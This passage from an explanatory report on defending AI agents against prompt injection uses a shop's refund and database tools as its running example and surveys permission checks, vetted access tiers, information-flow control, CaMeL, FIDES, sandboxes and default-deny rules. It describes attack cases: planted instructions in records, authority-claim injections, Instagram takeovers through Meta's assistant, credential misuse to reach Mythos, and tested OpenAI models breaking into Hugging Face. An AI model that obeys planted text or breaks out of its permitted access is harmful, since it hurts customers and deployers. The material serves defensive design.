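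The tool still fails the stranger test, since no shop would willingly let strangers take €1,000 a day. It also fails the Rule of Two, because the cap limits the total refunded but doesn't check whether each refund is due. The managers make an exception because the loss falls on the shop, has a known maximum and would not ruin the business. Shops accept some shoplifting and card fraud for similar reasons. But a month of theft at that cap would total €30,000 and cancel nearly 17 months of savings, so the exception makes sense only if the shop can stop a theft much sooner.

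No comparable cap works for the database. Limiting each query to one row would fail because a query can join thousands of records into a single piece of text and return it as one row. If the engineers also limited the amount of text, a patient visitor could still collect the records in smaller pieces. Unlike a wrongful refund, even a small leak would harm customers, and the shop could not get the data back, so the managers withhold the tool.

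They then follow the agencies' suggestion and ask whether the task needs an agent. In the test logs, the agent mostly used the database to help people who had lost their order number. A plain web form can do this. The customer enters an email address, and the form sends any order numbers under that address to it. A stranger who enters someone else's address learns nothing. The form sends each address at most one message a day, so nobody can use it to flood inboxes as attackers did with Zendesk.

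The email tool passes the trifecta test once the agent has no private data to send, and a deployer could argue that it satisfies the Rule of Two. The managers still withhold it because of the harm it could do to outsiders. The agent also has little need for it, since the shop's order system already sends confirmations in a fixed format to the address on the order, and customers who chat with the agent get their answer in the chat.

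The full order lookup would show a customer's name and address to anyone with the order number. The narrower version returns only the order's status and price, about as much as parcel companies reveal to anyone who enters a tracking number. It also keeps the agent from reading the customer's name, address and delivery note, the fields through which attacks succeeded most often in the engineers' test. The full version can wait until the shop can verify that an order belongs to the person asking about it.

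### The decision record

The estimates behind a decision like this will go out of date, and the people who made it may leave, so the shop writes a short record for each tool. This is the record for refunds.

| Entry | Refund tool |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, who also answers for the refund budget |
| Permission | Up to €200 per refund and €1,000 a day in total |
| Assumptions | About 500 hostile attempts a month; no more than 0.5% succeed; the payment software enforces the cap |
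| Release | Two weeks in which staff approve every refund; six weeks at €200 a day; then €1,000 a day |
| Withdrawal | Automatic if refunds reach the cap on two days in one week; immediate after one confirmed theft |
| Review | Any new channel, tool or model; a higher limit; more than 1,000 hostile attempts in a month |

The owner should be someone who would have to answer for the loss and has the authority to switch the tool off. An engineer whose job is to launch the agent is a poor choice. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations state in their policies who owns the risk. It also advises them to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, so the agent should not be able to edit the settings that implement this record.

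Writing down the assumptions lets the owner check them later. If next month's sample of conversations suggests 1,500 hostile attempts instead of 500, the estimate of 2.5 successes no longer holds.

The agencies recommend releasing an agent in phases, giving it more access and autonomy in each one and reducing both after failures. Each phase has to last long enough to reveal a problem. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, the shop has a 31% chance of seeing no successful attack in two weeks. The engineers would need 600 consecutive failed attempts, or about 36 days at the current rate, to say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.5%, so the second phase lasts six weeks. The low limit during this phase also keeps refunds few enough for staff to compare each one with the order, so the shop does not miss a theft and conclude that no attack succeeded. Willison passes on a warning from Johann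 Rehberger, the researcher who broke Claude Code's safety check, that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Withdrawal then doesn't depend on someone happening to look at the accounts. At the shop, the payment software disables refunds when the agent reaches the cap for the second time in a week, so a thief who takes as much as possible gets no more than €2,000 on those two days. A more patient thief could stay just below the cap, so staff also compare a random sample of refunds with the orders every week, even after the last phase has begun.

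Meta's response to the Instagram takeovers shows why detecting attacks matters as much as being able to switch a tool off. The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the assistant's ability to change email addresses and reset passwords on the evening of 29 May, the day the attacks on prominent accounts began. But the takeovers had started about six weeks earlier. Some victims said they could not reach a human through the normal support channels. The shop needs employees who can take over refunds at short notice, or its managers will hesitate to switch the tool off.

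A new tool should reopen the decisions about all the existing ones, because it may supply the property that was missing. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation connects a scheduling component from another company to an agent that handles support tickets. It doesn't properly review the component's privileges and gives it broad access from the start. An attacker takes over the component, uses account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Whoever approved the original support agent had not considered the scheduling component, which was added later.

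The shop should also reconsider the decision whenever the model changes, even if the developer reports better results. Where the developer allows it, the shop should fix the model's version so that it cannot change without the owner's knowledge. New channels are easier to miss because they are often added as small improvements. For example, if the shop lets visitors upload photographs of damaged goods, a stranger could upload a photograph of written instructions. The engineers would have to add photographs to the inventory and test attacks through them before the agent could keep its refund tool.

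## Limiting who can use a powerful tool

The shop's refund tool failed the stranger test because anyone could open the chat and ask for money. A deployer can sometimes fix this by limiting who can use a tool, without changing the tool itself. The most effective way is to run every tool call with the permissions of the person the agent is working for, so a hijacked agent can do no more than that person could.

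### Acting with the requester's permissions

*AI Agents Security*, a blog post on software design, recommends treating an agent as an outsider with the same access as its user, even if the company built the agent itself. In an online shop, the agent could read the product catalogue and the current customer's invoices, which she can already see. To change anything, it would have to use the shop's ordinary interface and pass the usual validation. If the customer persuaded the agent to request her neighbour's orders, the shop would refuse, just as it would if she edited the customer number in a web address.

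Suppose the online shop adds a login to its chat. A look-up would then work like this:

1. A customer logs in, and the shop's server records that this chat session belongs to customer 5120.
2. She asks where her parcel is and types an order number. The model writes a tool call containing that number.
3. The program that runs the tool takes the order number from the model's call, but takes the customer number from the server's session record, which the model cannot edit.
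4. The program asks the database for an order that matches both numbers.
5. It removes any fields she may not see, such as staff notes.
6. It adds what is left to the agent's context, and the model writes a reply.

If a customer types her neighbour's order number and adds a persuasive story, the model may call the program with that number. The database finds no order that matches both that number and her own customer number, so the program returns "not found". It gives the same answer for order numbers that don't exist, so she cannot find out which ones are real. The protection disappears if the developer also lets the model fill in the customer number, because the customer can then get the model to change it.

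Records the user is not allowed to see have to be filtered out before they reach the model, because the agent cannot reveal information it never received. A filter on the agent's replies would need to recognise a neighbour's address even if the agent had translated it or spelled it backwards. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend applying the user's permissions at retrieval, through the access system the company already runs. If a person cannot open a record in the normal application, the agent working for her should not be able to open it either.

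This restriction is similar to the fix for Hardy's compiler. It works even if nobody can fix the language model itself, because ordinary software carries out the model's requests.

The method protects the company and its other customers, but does much less for the person the agent is working for. A commenter on *AI Agents Security* noted that an agent that reads other customers' reviews could pick up planted instructions and act on them in the current customer's name. Another described a shared prompt with hidden instructions to buy gift cards for an attacker. Someone replied under the post that this is a risk to one user, and compared it to a fraudster talking a grandmother into buying gift cards, which is a much smaller problem for the bank than the fraudster doing the same to one of its tellers.

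Checking an employee's permissions may do little to restrict an agent that works for them, because those permissions may cover every customer. The check would not have stopped ForcedLeak, for example, where the agent worked for an employee but followed instructions from a stranger's web form.

### Logins, lists and roles

To run calls under the requester's permissions, the deployer has to know who the requester is, which usually requires a login. A login also makes repeated attacks harder, because the attacker has to create a new account each time the deployer suspends one. It adds little if anyone can open an account in ten seconds with a throwaway email address, unless the account also requires something scarce, such as a paid order. Some agents cannot require a login, such as Meta's support assistant, which was meant to help people who had lost access to their accounts.

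If only a few people need a tool, the deployer can list them by name. A short list is easy to check, but somebody has to remove people when they leave or change jobs. Larger organisations usually grant access by role, so someone who joins the finance team gets its tools and loses them when they leave the team. Either check must look at the right account, which the GitHub workflows described earlier failed to do.

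Each tool call should be checked, and refused unless a rule allows it. According to Help Net Security, the specialists consider this the most important pattern in agent security. If a deployer forgets to write a rule for a new tool, nobody can use it, and people will notice and report the problem. If calls were allowed by default, the same mistake would let everyone use the tool, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

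A company can also run separate agents for the public and for staff. A single agent that serves both must always hold the staff tools, so one mistake in the role check opens them to visitors. If the public agent has its own credentials and they cannot reach the staff systems, the same mistake does not expose them. The two agents should not share memory either, because a visitor could leave text there for the staff agent to read.

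### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Developers face a similar problem with the abilities of the model itself. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write an exploit (a working method of attack) is useful to both defenders and attackers, who often make identical requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift in April from restricting what its models would do towards verifying who was asking.

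In September, OpenAI limited who could use the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave the full functions to a small group of testers and planned a general release in which Astra refuses such work. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations.

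OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for security professionals, but at the end of November it still gave ordinary Blue users the standard version of Astra. Reduced refusals were available only to organisations approved for Daybreak Red, the higher tier, which individuals cannot apply for. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also requires Red to be switched on for each request.

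Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic says a detector monitors Fable's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps determine whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The company concludes that Fable offers an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 did.

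The boundary also depends on whether defenders or attackers usually do a given kind of work. Fable will look for flaws in source code, which defenders normally have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

### What applicants must show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which the company introduced in October 2026. OpenAI's two tiers work much the same way, but its help pages for applicants list less of the evidence it wants from organisations.

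| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or a business registration for an organisation; a description of their security work; certain account-security measures |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of professional security testing, such as an accreditation, staff certificates or a redacted test report |
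| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids, and a list of tasks the tier below does not allow |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | On request, details of the organisation, its security skills and its intended use |

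Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic also caps the number of people in the upper tiers, at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console goes over its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

Applicants confirm some conditions themselves, including that they run background checks. Other conditions apply to a workspace's settings, and the workspace stays inactive until it meets them, so they don't depend on the applicant's word.

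At most organisations, an administrator must assign the approved access to a role or workspace before anyone can use it. Anthropic recommends giving the strongest tier only to people whose work is still blocked at the tier below. OpenAI also leaves its access off by default. Both companies limit what approved customers can pass on to others. An approved security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over finished work, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers prompt the model. OpenAI sends companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

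Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual in OpenAI's programme can lose approval by removing the last qualifying security key from the account. OpenAI then requires a new identity check and a new application, which it does not promise to approve. An addendum to OpenAI's contract also makes most customers pay for third-party claims arising from misuse of their approved credentials, without the usual limit on liability, which gives companies a strong reason to limit how many users they have on their own lists.

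### How well vetting works

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, 95%. An attacker therefore gains far more help with such requests by getting into the Red tier than by getting into the Blue tier, which adds very little.

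There is also evidence that defenders benefit. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla used an earlier Mythos model to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers in November and credits it with finding many flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) collects press reports of 81 new flaws in Firefox and 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The reports disagree about whether the 948 had working exploits or were only potential issues.

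Results like these show that the models are powerful and that some vetted users put them to good use, but not how many attackers the vetting kept out. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Checking someone's passport doesn't show what they intend to do. A professional tester with an excellent record may still attack a system whose owner never agreed to it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model cannot reliably check this when it receives a request. Mythos 5.1 also readily accepts claims of authorisation, which makes the problem worse. Both companies therefore keep monitoring people after approving them.

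Unauthorized people also obtain accounts and credentials. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders gained access to the first Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it. They used a contractor's credentials and information from another company's data leak. The harm was slight, since they reportedly built simple websites and attempted no attacks, but Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners because it considered the model dangerous.

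The current rules make stolen credentials less useful. OpenAI requires individuals to hold a passkey on a physical device that nobody can copy, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days. A stolen access key therefore works for three or four days on average, which is plenty of time for an automated attack.

Even an honest user with a secure account can give the model text written by a stranger. Anthropic's lowest tier exists partly for malware analysis, which involves giving the model files that attackers wrote. Any instructions planted in those files reach a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Vetting the analyst leaves the model as exposed to hostile text as it would be in a public chat.

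### Privacy and exclusion

Vetting is intrusive for honest applicants. They may have to send a photo of their passport and a live selfie, and the developer then keeps records of their work. Anthropic requires this record keeping by default so that people can review the conversations its software flags. Security teams may be reluctant to agree, since their conversations can describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned alternative that combines automated monitoring with no data retention. Until it is widely available, everyone without an exemption gives up some privacy.

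Some people with a good reason to use the tools cannot get them. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to certain organisations in the United States. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn or explain a failed verification. The company also removed some approved users through a technical error and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. One user says in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the new check ruled him ineligible after more than a month of approved use. Nobody has confirmed his account, but it is consistent with the rules OpenAI describes.

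Lacking access to a powerful tool can matter most in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap. The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from a model with openly published weights.

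The strength of that complaint depends on how good open models are. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a restriction mainly hurts defenders. If the restricted model is clearly better, keeping it from attackers for even a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws it finds. The argument for restriction currently seems stronger for Astra and Mythos, but it weakens as open models improve, so developers should reconsider each restriction regularly.

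Few deployers need such strict identity checks. A shop that required a passport for a €40 refund would lose customers and have to protect the passport scans it collected.

### Refunds at the shop

The shop's engineers restrict refunds to logged-in customers and their own orders. When the agent requests a refund, the payment software takes the customer number from the session and checks that the order belongs to that customer. It refunds each order only once, for no more than the customer paid, and to the card used for the purchase. The limits of €200 per refund and €1,000 a day still apply.

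A successful attacker now gets back at most what they spent, and keeps the goods. Dishonest customers already try to get such refunds from human staff. Someone who breaks into another customer's account gains nothing from a refund, because the money goes to the victim's card. If a working attack spreads, as in the example with 301 successes, each refund requires a separate paid order.

The engineers also expect fewer attempts. Of the 20 hostile conversations in their sample, two came from people logged in to the shop's website, which suggests about 50 attempts a month instead of 500. If 0.5% succeed, the chance of at least one wrongful refund in a month falls from 92% to 22%, and the expected loss falls from €500 to €50 at most. Because this estimate is based on only two conversations, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 180 attempts, which would make the chance 59%. Some people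 who now attack anonymously may also open an account once they need one.

Customers who ordered without an account can't log in, so the shop emails a one-time link to the address on the order. Opening the link logs them in for that order only. Customers who can no longer read email at that address have to talk to an employee.

Even with a login, the managers decide not to return to the full order look-up. A customer may see her own name and address, but she can already find them on her account page, and the fields could still contain planted instructions. The engineers also split the agent's memory by account, so that text from one customer's chats no longer reaches another's. The agent keeps no memory for visitors who have not logged in.

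Customer-service staff get a separate agent, which runs under each employee's own login.

| Tool | Anyone in the chat | Logged-in customer | Staff agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order status and price | With the order number | Own orders | Any order |
| Refund | No | Own orders, within the limits | No; staff use the payment software |
| Email | No | No | No |
| Customer database | No | No | One record at a time |

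The staff agent can open one customer record at a time, as employees can in their usual software, and the public agent has no database credentials. But the records contain text that any of 80,000 customers may have written. When an employee asks an innocent question about a record, an agent with staff permissions reads that text.

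## Limiting what the agent can do after reading untrusted text

The shop's staff agent may read hostile text in customer records. The easiest precaution is to tell it in its standing instructions never to act on text in a record. This may help, but only the model enforces that instruction, and the hostile text is meant to mislead the model. Software outside the model can enforce a limit regardless of what the model has read.

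### Why a prohibition in the prompt is not a control

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem with memory protection. A modern processor never executes instructions from memory that the operating system has marked as data, so engineers can rely on that rule. They can't rely on a prohibition in a prompt in the same way, because the model may not follow it.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often such prohibitions fail. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, and gave the models between 71 and 182 of them at a time. It included 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its own field. Some tasks name the forbidden operation and others only imply it. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund.

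| Model | No restriction | Prompt lists the allowed tools and forbids the rest | Software hides and blocks forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model chose a forbidden tool. The prohibition lowered the rate for every model, but by very different amounts, and Haiku broke the prohibition more often than the small Llama model did. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 22% of those tasks despite the prohibition.

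These rates probably overstate the danger for Haiku, because Uppala required the models to call a tool in every task, so they could not refuse. A separate test let them make no call, and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. When only the prompt restricted tool use, Haiku made no call in 99% of those cases, compared with 13% for Llama. Newer models may follow a list of permitted tools almost perfectly, but a deployer would have to test them to find out.

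The zeros in the last column follow from the design and would be the same for any model. Uppala put a program between the agent and its tools. The program removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it, then checks every call in case the model names a hidden tool anyway. In a test on one machine, preparing the list typically took about 1.5 milliseconds.

This guarantee covers which tools an agent can use, but not how it uses them, so an agent allowed to pay refunds can still pay the wrong one. Uppala also excludes three failures: a stolen key that lets an attacker fake the agent's role, a false description planted in the list of tools, and a task passed to another agent with wider permissions. Hiding tools can also affect how well an agent handles permitted requests. With the shorter list, Llama's success rate on these requests rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from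 60.7% to 48.6%, although the program never refused a legitimate call.

### Blocking tools once untrusted text arrives

A fixed tool list has to include every powerful tool the agent will ever need, so those tools remain available even when the agent is reading text from strangers. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for protection against prompt injections.

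The bluntest way to limit the agent is to block its powerful tools for the rest of the session once it reads untrusted text. Software labels each piece of incoming data as trusted or untrusted. Once untrusted text enters the context, the software treats the whole context as untrusted, because any part of it could influence the model's next call. The software then refuses any call that would make a payment or send an email. Researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control.

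*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) tested the approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the software enforced its rules. But the agent also completed far fewer tasks when it wasn't under attack. In banking, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

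The loss is so large because many useful tasks require an agent to read outside text and then act on it. For example, an agent has to read a bill before paying it. Travel tasks hardly suffered because the rules let most travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data could leak.

The researchers also had the advantage of labels that were right by definition, because they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A deployer has to derive the labels from an inventory of channels, and if a channel is mislabeled as trusted, an attack can come through it without triggering any check.

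Google's widely used Gemini has a partial version of this design. Christodorescu and colleagues report that it disables some of its tools under certain conditions, but that a determined attacker can get around the restriction.

### Splitting the agent into two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way for an agent to use untrusted text without losing its tools. A "privileged" model has the tools but never sees the text, a "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools, and an ordinary program called the controller passes material between them.

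Suppose an employee asks the staff agent to summarise a customer's complaint and save the summary as a note for the warehouse:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and asks the controller to fetch the complaint.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the complaint to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
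5. The privileged model asks to save VAR2 as a note, and the controller inserts the text.

The model that chooses the tools never reads the complaint, so a malicious complaint could not make the agent open another record or pay a refund, though it could still make the summary false or empty.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the text contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that should create a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the privileged model receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the software sends them to the calendar without passing them through the privileged model. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" or a wrong date, but could not use the yes-or-no answer to send the privileged model a new instruction.

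Costa and colleagues tested a strict version that keeps all untrusted text in such variables and has no quarantined model to read it. They also built a system called FIDES, which adds the quarantined model and lets the main model open a variable, but the main model then loses its powerful tools. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
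|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Blocks powerful tools after untrusted text | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Keeps untrusted text in variables | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

No protected agent did best on every task, so a deployer would have to test them on its own tasks. Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty handling variables, and stronger models have since reduced that loss.

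Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an agent much harder to build, and a single mistake that shows raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A user can also make this mistake by pasting a stranger's text into a request.

### CaMeL

The two-model pattern also has a gap that its inventor missed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes of their last meeting. An attacker who can write in those notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model will then take the right steps but send the document to the wrong person, without ever having seen the hostile text.

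DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by checking the values in each call as well as the choice of tool. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line and records where every value came from and who may read it.
3. When a value is derived from another, it inherits that history, so an address found in an untrusted email is itself untrusted.
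4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule. Reading the latest email may always be allowed, while sending one may require a trusted recipient.
5. If the call breaks the rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduce task completion by up to 30%. The loss depends heavily on the task. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it performs poorly on open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where each step depends on what the agent has just read.

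*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where Anthropic's tests found the highest attack success rates. The privileged model writes a complete plan before it sees any screenshot, with branches for situations it expects. A quarantined model then describes the screen, and a checker stops the task if it detects an attack.

Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to reason about, so he worries about any system that expects ordinary users to do so. A company can assign an engineer to the rules, so CaMeL is more realistic for a company deploying an agent than for someone running a personal assistant.

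FIDES and CaMeL both assume an honest user. That suits the shop's staff agent, which takes requests from employees. In the public chat, the person making the request may be the attacker, so a plan based on that request should get no special trust. Blocking tools after the agent reads untrusted text would not work there, because the first message in any chat would disable refunds. The public agent needs limits on each tool call.

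### Risk-aware causal gating

CaMeL lets the model request any tool and then checks the request. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) instead proposes hiding a dangerous tool from the model until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. The paper calls this risk-aware causal gating.

A deployer first describes each tool by what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be established before anyone may use it. Sending an email, for instance, might require a confirmed recipient. At every step, the software looks for the route to the user's goal with the lowest score:

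score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading adds 0 to the total risk, a reversible change adds 1, and an irreversible or external action adds 4. The deployer chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps the software will take to avoid risk. With λ = 2, one irreversible action adds 8 to the score, so the software chooses a safe route unless that route takes more than eight extra steps.

The software then shows the model only the tools for the next step on that route, and hides any risky tool that has not been authorised. If a confirmation step could supply the fact needed for authorisation, the software shows that step instead. Otherwise, it keeps the tool hidden and asks for a person to help. An agent asked only to summarise an email therefore never sees the tool for sending one.

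Iyer and Babu ran 240 injection attempts against each of seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. With gating, no attempt triggered the dangerous call it targeted, and the agents finished every task that legitimately required a risky tool. A similar filter that ignored risk let 25% of the attacks through. Gating used about 17% more tokens than that filter because it added confirmation steps. In a simulation with λ lowered to 0.5, only 89% of tasks were completed with gating.

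The method appeared to stop every attack without reducing the number of completed tasks, but in tests where the researchers wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves. They have not tried it on AgentDojo. Its completion rate is therefore not comparable with the figures for FIDES. The protection also depends on attackers being unable to forge an authorisation. When the researchers allowed forgery, 25% of attacks succeeded.

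Gating doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible. In the researchers' own example, an employee asks the agent to reply to Dana's email. Opening that email counts as confirming the recipient, based on verified details about the sender. The agent can then send messages with Dana's text in its context, so a deployer would still need a separate check on whom the reply goes to.

### What has reached products

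Microsoft has done the most visible work on bringing these designs to developers. In May, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public project, where one report contains planted instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the software then labels the session private. Because the comment tool accepts only public material, the software blocks the comment even if the model tries to follow the instructions.

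Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant. So far, this support covers selected tools for working with GitHub. Both versions are experimental and off by default, so most people who use agents built with these products probably don't have this protection yet.

Default labels can also treat untrusted text as trusted. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label loses the protection without any warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. GitHub's labels treat everything in a private project as trusted, even a customer's bug report that an employee has copied into it.

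Simpler restrictions that don't track where text came from, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, have gone further.

### Sandboxes and outbound traffic

Some agents have to run code, and a list of permitted commands can't cover everything that code might do. These agents can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files, credentials and network addresses that its operator has provided. An attacker who takes control of a sandboxed agent can do damage only within that environment.

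A good sandbox holds only copies of the files the task needs, and no passwords. The deployer deletes it after each task so that nothing an attacker leaves behind can affect the next one. Every tool has to run inside the sandbox, including file readers like the one that exposed a key in Anthropic's GitHub agent.

The sandbox should also block outgoing network traffic except to a short list of addresses. This protects outsiders as well as the deployer's data. The list needs upkeep because a company may let a listed domain expire, and an attacker can then register it.

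An agent that cannot make network requests can still leak data through the links and images in its replies. Willison recommends allowing links and images only if they point to approved sites that will not expose data sent to them. Microsoft suggests treating an unapproved site as a public channel, so that the rule against publishing private data also covers links to it. The shop's staff agent displays no images and can link only to the shop's own pages.

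Agents that use a web browser are harder to confine. Rules about mouse clicks are of little use, because the same click can open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which make the effect of an action easier to recognise. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site or to the user's session. Working out such a rule from a one-line request is still an unsolved problem, especially when the user then asks for something else.

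### Checking every call

After a deployer gives an agent a tool, software still has to check whether each call is allowed. The most useful checks are on the call's arguments, such as the amount of a payment, the recipient of a message or the folder that holds a file.

Christodorescu and colleagues report on Progent, a language for writing rules about which tool calls an agent may make, under what conditions, and what happens to other calls. In benchmark tests, such rules reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% with little effect on ordinary tasks. Developers can write the rules by hand or have a language model write them for each task. Handwritten rules always treat the same call the same way, while a model can adapt the rules to the task but may write a bad one.

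Permissions can also expire. In Lin and colleagues' system, each permission to use a tool lasts for a limited time or number of calls. An agent that needs to open one file could receive a permission that works once. The whole system, which also uses language models to judge doubtful calls, lowered attack success by about 42% on average, so a deployer who relied on it alone would still be exposed to attacks.

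Spending caps, such as the shop's daily limit on refunds, restrict the total across many calls. Similar caps can limit how many emails an agent sends, how many records it opens or how much computing time it uses.

A default-deny policy refuses every call that no rule permits. Microsoft gives an example for an agent that posts messages in Teams, its workplace chat service:

1. If the agent has read only trusted material, the software allows the message.
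2. Otherwise, it looks up the members of the channel and compares them with the people who may already read the information in the message.
3. If every member may read it, the software allows the message.
4. If some may not, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access.
5. If none of these rules applies, it refuses.

Checks like this can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his unread emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to see them yet, has asked about them. The agent reads both emails before it replies. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both, so the software will not let the agent send Marco the reply without asking.

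That rule is so cautious that it blocks harmless messages. The software cannot determine which email influenced a sentence, so it treats both as influences and would stop even a reply to Marco that never mentioned sales. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that in a long session the restrictions accumulate until the software blocks nearly everything. Starting each task with an empty context prevents much of this.

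### Human approval as the last control

When no rule can settle whether to allow a tool call, a deployer can send it to a person for approval. This step should come last because it is slow and people are bad at screening calls. Before then, software should allow the calls it can establish are safe and refuse those no employee should ever approve, without asking anyone.

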